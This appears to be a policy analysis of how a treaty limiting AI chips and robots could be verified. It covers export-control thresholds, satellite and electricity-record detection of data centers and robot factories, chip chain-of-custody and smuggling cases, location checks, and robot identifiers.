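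A robot with no network connection is harder to hijack, so this workaround partly serves the purpose of the US rule. But it would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to preserve the need for human workers, because a disconnected robot can still work.

China's rule is harder to design around because a robot has to stay below every limit. A four-legged robot that weighs 85 kg with a 12 kg battery could get below the 80 kg limit with a lighter battery. Without any battery, though, it would still weigh 73 kg, and the limit for that weight is 65 kg, so the manufacturer would also have to take more than 8 kg out of the body. Speed is easier to adjust. Software could hold a robot to 19 km/h until it reached the buyer, who could then remove the restriction. The announcement doesn't specify how to test top speed or range, so it's unclear whether a software limit would count.

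The Chinese rule's treatment of products that fall just outside the controls would be worth copying in a treaty. The exporter has to list the product's exact specifications on the customs form, and customs officers can hold the shipment if they doubt them. An inspector with access to those forms could see when many products began to appear with specifications just below the control threshold.

Precise thresholds don't help if the paperwork is false. 蒋 and colleagues describe Odyssey Robot, a company registered in Delaware that told the FCC it had developed and made its drone in California and that a Texas firm had assembled it. The Texas firm denied any connection, and test reports in Odyssey's own application showed that the drone had been tested in China. In July 2026 the FCC preliminarily found that the drone was foreign-made and began proceedings to revoke its approval.

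Limits on chips are harder to evade by designing products just below a threshold, because the draft treaty adds chips together and a slower chip still counts toward the total. Under an 80 kg threshold for robots, a country could have any number of 79 kg robots without any of them counting. A limit on robots could avoid this by capping a national total, if the parties could agree on what to add up.

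### When is a factory lights-out?

Companies such as Siemens in Germany and JD.com in China have announced "dark" factories that can run without people. CSET finds it unclear how many robots these plants use, whether they are comparable with one another, and which metrics would allow a comparison. Several metrics are possible, but a factory owner could appear to satisfy each of them without actually doing so.

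Suppose a treaty required at least one production worker for every 1,000 cars a plant makes in a year. A plant that makes 200,000 cars with 50 workers would be 150 workers short. It could comply by hiring 150 people to watch the machines, which at $60,000 each per year would cost $9 million, or $45 per car. The required ratio would also have to differ between industries, because sewing shirts takes far more labor per dollar of output than refining oil.

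A limit on hours without staff would be even cheaper to satisfy. If a plant counted as lights-out once it had run for eight hours with nobody inside, the owner could send a technician through every seven hours. The treaty could instead require a minimum number of people on every shift, but the owner could again pay people to do nothing useful.

Robots per worker is the measure with the most data. South Korea has the highest national figure, at about 1,000 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, according to CSET. For a single plant, the figure depends on where its boundary lies. A plant with 500 robots and 50 workers has ten robots per worker. If its owner registers it together with a neighboring workshop that has 950 workers and no robots, the figure drops to 0.5. The owner could also lower the figure by replacing robot arms with specialized machines that do the same job but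 don't meet the definition of a robot.

None of these measures shows whether a plant needs its workers. A robot-building line is easier to define because the definition can refer to what the line makes. A treaty could require states to declare any plant that makes more than, say, 1,000 robots a year, much as the chemical weapons treaty sets tonnage thresholds for listed chemicals. An owner might avoid declaring by building 900 robots at each of several plants, or by shipping kits for customers to assemble. The treaty would need to add up production under common ownership and count kits as robots. China's rule already covers robots that can be combined into a controlled robot, which is a starting point for the wording on kits.

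### The same arms in a car plant

Dual use makes even a good definition difficult to apply. A car plant might have 600 robot arms that weld and lift car bodies. Suppose the owner moves 60 of them to another building and fits them with new grippers and programs to assemble robots. Under the ISO definition, there are 600 robots both before and after the move. The US and Chinese definitions exclude the arms in both places, even though 60 of them now make robots.

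A treaty could require owners to report when they move a robot arm, but factories have ordinary reasons to rearrange their equipment. An owner could also leave the arms in place and convert part of the car line. The parts wouldn't necessarily reveal the new line either, since CSET finds that nearly all suppliers of robot components also serve other industries, such as cars and aerospace.

The conversion would be harder than this suggests. CSET describes dexterous gripping as a problem engineers haven't fully solved, and industrial arms usually have few sensors for their surroundings. Arms from a car plant could probably weld and lift robot frames, but they might struggle to thread cables through a robot's wrist. For now, a converted line would probably need people for the delicate work.

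AI chips, like robots, are dual use. But a chip's performance score shows roughly how much it could contribute to a forbidden training run, and robots have no equivalent score. A treaty can therefore count chips regardless of their intended use.

The parties could try counting motorized joints. By CSET's figures, a humanoid typically has 20 to 30 or more motors, an industrial arm 6 or 7, and a wheeled warehouse robot 2 to 4 for driving. A national allowance of 2.5 million joints would permit 100,000 humanoids with 25 joints each, or about 417,000 six-joint arms. Small robots would now count toward the limit. However, this unit treats one humanoid as equal to about four arms, even though a large arm may lift loads that no humanoid can. The parties could weight each type of machine differently, but they would have to negotiate the weightings, whereas they can look up a chip's speed on its data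 sheet.

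## What satellites and power records reveal from outside

Satellites cannot count chips or robots because both sit inside buildings. A government looking for undeclared ones from abroad has to find the right building and then work out what happens inside it. A large AI data center is fairly easy to find and identify because it has to get rid of an unusual amount of heat. A factory of the same size is just as easy to find, but a plant that builds robots may look the same from above as one that builds washing machines.

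### Heat gives large data centers away

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a big data center needs a lot of outdoor equipment to remove that heat. Koopmanschap and Barten examine this equipment at data centers of three sizes.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment outside | Where else the equipment is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on very large buildings |
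| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few small outdoor units | Similar units are on 43% of US commercial buildings |

The 10 MW site is conspicuous because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building with only about 2,000 m² of floor space. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore rare enough to investigate. At 1 MW the cooling equipment is no longer out of proportion to the building, and at 100 kW the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

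A site is detected by its power use, so the amount of computing that can escape notice depends on how efficient the chips are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Chinese data center in Inner Mongolia uses 170 MW to supply the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about 2.1 kW each. With those chips, a 10 MW site would hold only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. With more efficient chips, it would hold more, and a site that satellites can pick out today may be replaced by one that does the same work with much less cooling.

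### How good is the evidence for a 10 MW limit?

The 10 MW figure is based largely on one program, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four sites are very few, since software that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites Clymer tested. If there were ten, software that misses one in four larger sites could still have found them all.

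They also give no rate of false alarms. A government searching a whole country would have to run a classifier on images of every plausible building. If there were a million such buildings and the software wrongly flagged 1%, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open-source analysis, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

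The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, is less optimistic. It warns that finding even very large data centers (at least 50 to 100 MW, well above the supposed limit) from scratch may not be feasible, because the buildings can be too generic. It treats imagery as better suited to tracking known sites.

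The two views are easier to reconcile if recognizing a data center in a picture is much easier than finding it on a map. But Amazon's standard data center is a counterexample to a simple 10 MW rule. The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, notes that this design has no obvious cooling fans outside, although it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips produce more heat in less space. For now, an analyst who looked only for cooling towers would miss some big sites.

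A government could probably afford the satellite images for a search, and checking the false leads looks harder. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. China covers about 9.6 million km², so one complete set would cost around $144 million at the lowest price. Images at the 50 cm resolution needed to identify equipment would cost more, but a government could save money by skipping the empty desert and using its own satellites.

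### What Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI's catalog of large AI data centers is the best public test of what outsiders can find. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described it as covering 13 sites, all in the United States. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the catalog locates 15% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips they count worldwide.

The catalog has since grown to 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of capacity for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%. Coverage has clearly risen, although the two figures may not be directly comparable because the 15% is a share of chips and the 45% is a share of computing capacity.

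Epoch AI's researchers usually learn about a site from news reports, company announcements or social media, and then use satellite images to locate and measure it. Satellites therefore didn't discover 45% of AI computing on their own, and the other 55% isn't necessarily hidden. After *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, for example, the researchers searched Madison County, saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. They sometimes find one site while looking for another, as when a search for part of a Meta data center in Ohio also turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites.

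Nearly all of this depends on owners who aren't trying to hide. American developers file for building and air-quality permits, and many local governments put the documents online. Epoch AI says it has less information about many other countries. The catalog also concentrates on big sites, which average about 157 MW. That is nearly 16 times the 10 MW limit that Koopmanschap and Barten propose, so the catalog provides little evidence about how many sites of that size an outsider would find. Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

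Sales records can link many more chips to their owners than to particular buildings, but inspectors can't locate the chips from an owner's name alone.

### Electricity records

An inspector with access to a utility's electricity records could also search them for data centers. A data center's power use stays high and fairly flat, whereas most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night.

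Many other customers also draw large amounts of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount because it misses some corporate and Chinese facilities. Metal smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run continuously, as do cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. Judging by electricity use alone, even a very large AI data center could be mistaken for a mine.

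There are many more candidates at smaller sizes. Pilz and Heim estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than 100 kW. Shops with large refrigerators, telephone exchanges and other businesses also draw power around the clock, so a steady 100 kW load could belong to any of millions of customers in the United States.

Koopmanschap and Barten hope to narrow the search by combining electricity records with images, which they describe as independent sources of evidence. If each wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 100, and the errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only one in 10,000. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the two methods will often wrongly flag the same buildings. A hospital, for example, has chillers on its roof because it uses a lot of power day and night. The utility also has to hand over its records, which a government that is breaking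 an agreement is unlikely to allow.

All of these estimates assume that nobody has tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with deliberate concealment, inspectors couldn't rule out hidden data centers of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. They add that how much concealment could achieve is very uncertain and needs more study. Some of the proposed treaties set limits much lower than these sizes, so inspectors could miss a cluster that exceeds them. Baker and colleagues list satellite images among the "less robust mechanisms" that could supplement their six main layers of verification.

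### Checking a known site

Once inspectors know where a data center is, images become much more useful. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, its researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They think 80% of their estimates of the power a site's computers draw are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

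Power estimates based on cooling equipment can also be badly wrong. Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin led to an estimate of 1.5 GW for a single building, which was far too high. Even with a good estimate, inspectors are still unsure which chips are inside, who is using them and for what.

Images can also catch companies exaggerating. The Federation of American Scientists compared pictures of a data center under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the announcements of its builder, Khazna. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. A picture from April 3 shows that workers had not even finished the foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. (Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".)

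The most relevant case for a treaty is xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The company could get permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025. After residents complained, it started removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outsiders could see both the violation of this numerical limit and its correction from the air because gas turbines stand outdoors in rows. The photographs would not have revealed a violation of a limit on the number of chips inside the building.

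### A robot-building line has little to see

Robots, like almost all factory products, are assembled indoors. None of the research on data centers tests whether an analyst can identify a robot factory, so the comparison has to be based on what the same methods measure.

High-resolution satellite images typically show an industrial site's buildings, fences, roads and vehicles, which is enough to find a factory. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a team that analyzes such images of nuclear facilities, but a nuclear reactor has unusual structures outside, while an assembly plant may have only a roof, a parking lot and some loading docks. The Federation of American Scientists advises that a large building with nothing but trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse rather than a data center. An analyst who followed that advice would classify a robot factory as a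 warehouse too.

A rough calculation shows how little power the factory might need. Imagine a line that makes 10,000 humanoid robots a year and runs for 8,000 hours, which is 1.25 robots an hour. The other inputs here are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements from a real plant:

- Each robot takes 40 hours from the first part to the final test, so about 50 unfinished robots are in the building at any time.
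- Each of them takes up 40 m², including the machines working on it and the aisles. That makes 2,000 m², and parts and finished robots need as much again, for a total of 4,000 m².
- The line has 200 machines that draw 1 kW each on average, or 200 kW. Lighting, ventilation and compressed air add 100 W per square meter, or 400 kW.

The total is 600 kW, or 6% of the power used by the 10 MW data center, though this factory would have twice the floor area. The difference in heat per square meter of floor is even greater, at about 5,000 W for the data center and 150 W for the factory, so the factory doesn't need the oversized cooling equipment that makes the data center stand out.

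The conclusion would hold even if these assumptions were far off. To draw 10 MW all year, the line would have to use 8,760 kWh on each robot, enough to run a 1 kW machine nonstop for a year. Even if the power estimate were ten times too low, the line would use less than the smallest data center that satellites are supposed to find reliably.

On the same assumptions, ten of these lines would draw about 6 MW in total and could assemble 100,000 humanoids a year, about the output that a Chinese official forecast for 2026.

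This covers only assembly. Making the motors, battery cells and metal parts would take more energy and space, so a company that did everything on one site would have a much bigger plant. It would still look like other plants that make these parts.

Construction is also less likely to expose a robot line than a data center. A data center like OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, takes a few thousand construction workers and around two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. That gives analysts time to notice the cleared land, even in free, low-resolution images. A 4,000 m² assembly line could go into an existing factory, so there might be no construction to see.

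### Traffic, lights and heat

Analysts might be able to estimate a known car factory's output by counting the trucks that leave it. A plant that makes 200,000 cars a year ships about 800 per working day, or 100 truckloads if each truck carries eight.

The robot line would ship 40 robots per working day. If each weighed 30 kg, like the small humanoid in the previous section, a day's output would weigh 1.2 tonnes. Packed in crates of one cubic meter, it would fill about half of a large trailer. A satellite passing overhead once a day would usually photograph no outgoing truck, and doubling production would add one truck every two days. Deliveries of parts would add to this, but the total would still be too small to stand out from an industrial estate's normal traffic.

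It is even harder to judge from outside whether the factory needs workers. A satellite could confirm that Siemens and JD.com have built the lights-out factories they announced. But a factory that is dark at night may be running without workers or may be closed until morning.

Electricity records could distinguish a lights-out factory, which runs without workers, from a closed one, because a closed factory uses little power. They would not distinguish it from a factory with three shifts of workers, since both run all night. An inspector could then check the parking lot for cars. A building with high power use at night, no lights and no cars would be a better candidate for a lights-out factory, but cold-storage warehouses and data centers also fit that description.

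The Federation of American Scientists suggests using thermal satellite images to study heat from the walls, roofs and cooling systems of data centers. SatVu, a British company, launched a satellite in March 2026 that takes thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. Such images might also show whether a factory is operating on a cold night, but they would not show whether it is making robots or other goods.

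Changes at a known factory may reveal more than any single reading. Suppose a plant used power mainly by day for years, then started running all night while the number of cars outside fell by half. The owner may have automated it, or may have moved the staff to another site and hired a bus company. Either way, an inspector would have a reason to visit and ask.

Inspectors can check from outside that a factory has closed more easily than they can check what it makes. If an agreement required a state to shut a robot plant, they would not need to know what any activity there was for. Regular deliveries, a full parking lot or a steady 600 kW load would each be suspicious. For limits on robots, outside observation would be most useful where the agreement bans all activity at a site, and least useful where it allows a factory to keep making cars but not robots.

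## What production records and built-in identifiers can trace

Inspectors who can't tell from outside what a building contains can instead record how many chips or robots leave the factories that make them and follow each one to its user. If those records are complete, the number that inspectors can't account for is the most a state could be hiding. The method suits chips much better than robots, although smugglers have already diverted hundreds of thousands of chips.

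### Why chips can be followed from the factory

A chain of custody is a record of who holds an item at each stage between manufacture and use. It is easiest to start when every item passes through only a few companies, as advanced AI chips do. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the main stages of production. A lithography machine uses light to print circuits onto silicon, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors. Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, made mainly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, whose stacked chips supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the processor to its memory.

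Inspectors at these plants could record every chip in a ledger and track it until it is installed in a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten would normally prohibit transfers to anywhere else.

Inspectors can also check records from different stages of production against each other. Suppose a chip model needs eight stacks of memory. If the memory makers ship 8 million stacks for it, the packaging plants can produce at most 1 million chips. If those plants report only 900,000 chips, then 800,000 stacks are unaccounted for.

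China is building a second supply chain outside this one, though it is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. But Chinese memory production should grow through 2030, so a treaty would also need inspectors at Chinese chip and memory plants.

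The chip supply chain is narrow only at the start. Finished chips go to companies that assemble servers, then to resellers, cloud providers and other buyers in many countries. Most known losses happen at these later stages.

### Who owns 20.2 million chips

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures on chip ownership from Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Owners*. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, they count 15.7 million that Epoch AI could attribute to a particular company. Of the remaining 4.5 million (about 22%), roughly 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers, whom the database treats as one group, and 3.36 million belong to other owners.

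The 22% overstates how many chips are untraceable, because the "Other" owners include well-known companies, such as the cloud provider CoreWeave, as well as unidentified buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough to fill 100 data centers of 10,000 chips each, the size at which they expect satellite detection to start failing. The strictest draft treaty starts monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s, and a million H100s would make 62,500 clusters of that size.

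Epoch AI reached the 15.7 million figure without tracing individual chips. It estimated total sales from company earnings, analysts' reports and news coverage, then divided the total among the buyers. It usually counts a chip as delivered when the maker records the revenue, which can be when the chip reaches a server assembler. Weeks or months may pass before anyone switches it on.

Ownership data also doesn't show who uses a chip or where it is. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so Epoch AI's database attributes the rented chips to the cloud companies that own them. The database does not track which country the chips are in. If one of the big cloud companies moved 20,000 chips to a secret building, its total in the database would stay the same.

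Even without a treaty, outsiders can estimate how many chips exist and who bought most of them. To establish a chain of custody, inspectors would need serial numbers and delivery addresses, which sellers mostly have but don't publish.

### How chips leave the chain

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The smuggling that followed is the best available evidence of how well anyone can track chips after they are sold.

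Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, it estimated how many dealers sell banned chips inside China and how many chips each one sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but both depend on guesses about undetected diversion. Epoch AI guesses that about 25% of diverted computing power comes to light, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

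Comparing a company's chip imports with the chips found at its sites can expose missing chips and show inspectors which company to visit. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI accepts that possibly none did.

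Investigators can compare countries' customs records in the same way. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, this gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Mismatches can also have innocent causes, such as goods that only pass through a country, so the gap is a lead and not proof of smuggling.

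The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a senior vice president, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to send its servers to China. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers and that at least $510 million of these went on to China, according to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said the men had violated its policies.

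The most useful part of the case for a treaty is how the men allegedly got past inspections. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarizes the court papers. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises. Prosecutors say these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December, just before a visit by US Commerce Department inspectors, a recording captured the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on November 12, 2026. The vice president, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man remains at large.

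If the allegations are true, the inspectors' count was exactly right but didn't show whether the servers were real, because they had counted only boxes and stickers. Turning on a random sample of servers and reading the chips' built-in identifiers would probably have exposed the dummies.

Smuggling has continued through other routes. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China. In November, a CBS News investigation found that some US-based, Chinese-owned companies had bought advanced chips and leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

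The Commerce Department announced on November 16 that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a license. It exempted buyers with headquarters in the United States. A Chinese-owned firm with an American head office might therefore be exempt, depending on how the department defines a headquarters.

These cases are an imperfect guide to how a government would cheat on a treaty. The smugglers were private businesses that had to hide from American investigators and work through countries that had no interest in helping them. A government could use its own customs service and police to protect the scheme. But it would also have agreed to let inspectors see its records, which China never did under the American export rules.

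### Location checks in law and in products

Inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. In the basic technique, a trusted computer at a known place sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must have come from a chip no more than 200 km away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

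The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some kind of location check for exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

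Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach the bill to the annual defense package. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

The law might not require chips to report anything. The version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, and that an owner who knows the date can move equipment beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro allegations support the objection, because the alleged sticker swapping the night before an inspection would have required knowing that inspectors were coming. The committee's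 text also gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on November 30 that specialized AI cloud providers outside the United States must install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, and Nvidia will add physical checks after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in the ownership count. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

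Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* explains that customers install the software themselves and that it estimates location from signal delays, about as precisely as ordinary internet services do. That should be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Germany, but it is less reliable near a border and wouldn't show which of two neighboring buildings a chip was in. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The loss of signal would be suspicious, but chips also stop reporting when they break, so inspectors would need to see the broken ones.

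Confirming a chip's identity is a separate problem from locating it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can't do this for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers.

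All of these measures apply to chips that leave the United States, so China could not use them to check the much larger stock that stays there. A treaty would need the same checks on those chips, and China would be very unlikely to accept Nvidia's software as a way to verify either side's compliance. The technique could work for a treaty if both governments could inspect the code and run the trusted computers together.

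### How many robots there are, and who makes them

Robot makers publish much weaker data. Global Times reported that China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and that a Chinese official expects 100,000 or more for the full year. Inc. Russia reported output of 16,000 humanoids for 2025, when Chinese companies made more than 80% of the world's total. It also cited a Counterpoint Research forecast that the market would pass 100,000 in 2027, a level China alone will reach a year earlier if the Chinese official is right.

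Industrial robots are far more numerous. *China experiences physical AI surge* (Stieler, 2025) uses data from the International Federation of Robotics to put installations in 2024 at roughly 520,000, with 54% of them in China, 17% in the European Union, 8% in Japan and 7% in the United States. The federation estimated that about 4.7 million industrial robots were in use worldwide at the end of that year.

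The federation reaches its estimate of 4.7 million for most countries by adding up past deliveries and assuming that each robot retires after 12 years, rather than by counting machines on factory floors. A well-maintained arm may run longer, and an owner may scrap another after five years. The estimate is good enough for following an industry, but an inspector couldn't use it to show that a particular country had 50,000 arms too many.

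Robots are few enough to register. There are fewer of them than AI chips, and governments already register tens of millions of new cars a year, each with its own identification number. But robots are harder to police than cars, because most are kept inside private buildings, while cars use public roads, where an officer can check a license plate.

The number of manufacturers is a bigger problem. Humanoid production is fairly concentrated at present. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about 57% of the 2025 total, and the top five made about 72%. But CSET cites a list of at least 38 companies developing 47 models, and nearly all the leading ones entered the market within the past decade. A new humanoid maker can buy many of its parts off the shelf, whereas a new maker of advanced AI chips would need machines that only ASML sells.

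The market shares reported for industrial robots show how poor the data are. CSET reports that four companies (ABB, FANUC, Yaskawa and KUKA) control an estimated 75% of the world market. Stieler writes that Chinese suppliers now have more than half of China's market. If China takes 54% of new robots, its own suppliers should account for at least 27% of the world total. That leaves at most 73% for everyone else, which is less than the share CSET gives the four companies. An inspector would want to know whether the claims are compatible, as they might be if one measures revenue and the other units, or if KUKA, which is German but Chinese-owned, is counted in both groups.

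A register could cover humanoids more completely than industrial arms, millions of which have already been built. Nearly all humanoids date from 2025 or later, so a register that opened soon could include most of those ever built, and inspectors would have few older ones to look for.

### Counting robots by their parts

If inspectors can't be sure they know every robot maker, they could count parts instead. Every humanoid needs dozens of joints, and a hidden assembly line would still need a source of components. Inspectors would compare what suppliers shipped with what declared robot makers used, and investigate any difference.

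The parts differ a lot in how useful such a count would be.

| Part | Use in robots | Value as a counting point |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 20 to 30 or more in a humanoid, 6 or 7 in an arm | Low, because many other products use similar motors |
| Precision reducers (compact gears that slow a motor and increase its turning force) | Many of the joints in humanoids and arms | Moderate, because a few firms dominate some types |
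| Bearings | Almost every rotating joint | Very low, because nearly all machinery contains them |
| Onboard AI chips | One or more in most humanoids, often none in an arm | Fairly high for humanoids, low for arms |

Reducers look like the best mechanical parts to trace. CSET reports that one Japanese company, Harmonic Drive Systems, has 80% of the market for the type of precision gear it makes, so its sales records alone would cover a large part of the supply. But robot makers can design robots that don't use a particular gear. Some use custom gearboxes, and some joints are driven directly by the motor, without a reducer.

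Estimating the number of robots from the number of reducers is also uncertain, because CSET finds no standard list of parts for a robot. If 2 million reducers disappear from the records, they could be in 100,000 humanoids with 20 reducers each or about 67,000 with 30 each. They could also be in machine tools, since most suppliers sell to several industries.

Small errors in the records could conceal a whole production line. Suppose a country makes 100,000 humanoids a year with 20 reducers each and installs 280,000 arms with six each. Together they need 3.68 million reducers. If the records are off by 2%, about 74,000 reducers are missing, which is enough for 3,700 humanoids. An error of that size could easily come from spare parts, faulty units and stock in warehouses. (Twenty reducers per humanoid is an assumption for illustration, and real designs vary.)

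A state could also make the parts itself. If a hidden robot line had its own gear workshop, the gears would not appear in a supplier's sales records, though inspectors might still notice purchases of machine tools or special steel.

Onboard chips are more promising because some of the records may already exist. Stieler describes Nvidia as, for now, the central supplier of computing hardware to Chinese humanoid makers. If governments were already tracking AI chips, they could extend the ledger to the chip models used in robots. A maker that bought 20,000 robot computers but declared 5,000 robots would then need to explain the difference.

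This would work only while robot makers depended on a few chip suppliers, and Huawei is trying to become another supplier. It would also be of little use for tracing industrial arms, which CSET lists among the robots that need the least computing power. The arms in a car plant run on ordinary industrial controllers.

### What an identifier on a robot would prove

On December 2, 2026, China's industry ministry said it would seek comments on a plan for a mandatory national standard on humanoid robots. The standard would require every robot to carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier, Global Times reported. It would cover a robot's whole life and set duties for manufacturers, operators and recyclers.

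The ministry's purpose is consumer protection, and most of the proposal concerns privacy and emotional dependence. For example, a robot would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it is switched on. The ministry is still consulting on whether to develop the standard. But China makes most of the world's humanoids, and if it goes ahead, a treaty could build on a numbering system that China had set up for its own reasons.

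An identifier would let an inspector match a robot to an entry in a register. The register could give the robot's maker, model, owner and permitted site, which the inspector could confirm on the spot. Identifiers would also make violations easier to recognize, because even a single robot without a valid number would be a violation, and a whistleblower's photograph might be enough to start an inquiry. Without identifiers, an inspector who finds 40 robots in a warehouse has to work out whether they put the country over its limit.

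How much a match proves depends on the type of identifier. A printed number has the same weakness as the server stickers. A secret key inside a chip is much harder to copy, because the robot can prove that it holds the key without revealing it. If a manufacturer deliberately put the same key in two robots, inspectors might find the duplicates by sampling. Suppose an owner had 10,000 registered robots and one copy of each. If inspectors read the identifiers of 1,000 machines chosen at random from all 20,000, they should expect to find about 25 matching pairs. They would have to take the readings at nearly the same time, so that nobody could claim a match was a single robot that had moved and been read twice.

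That calculation assumes that inspectors can reach the copies. If the copies are all in a hidden building, inspectors will find none. An identifier proves that one registered robot exists, but it can't show whether there are others without identifiers. Inspectors could watch the gates of declared factories, as they once did for missiles, and check that every robot leaves with a number, but a factory they don't know about would have no reason to number its robots.

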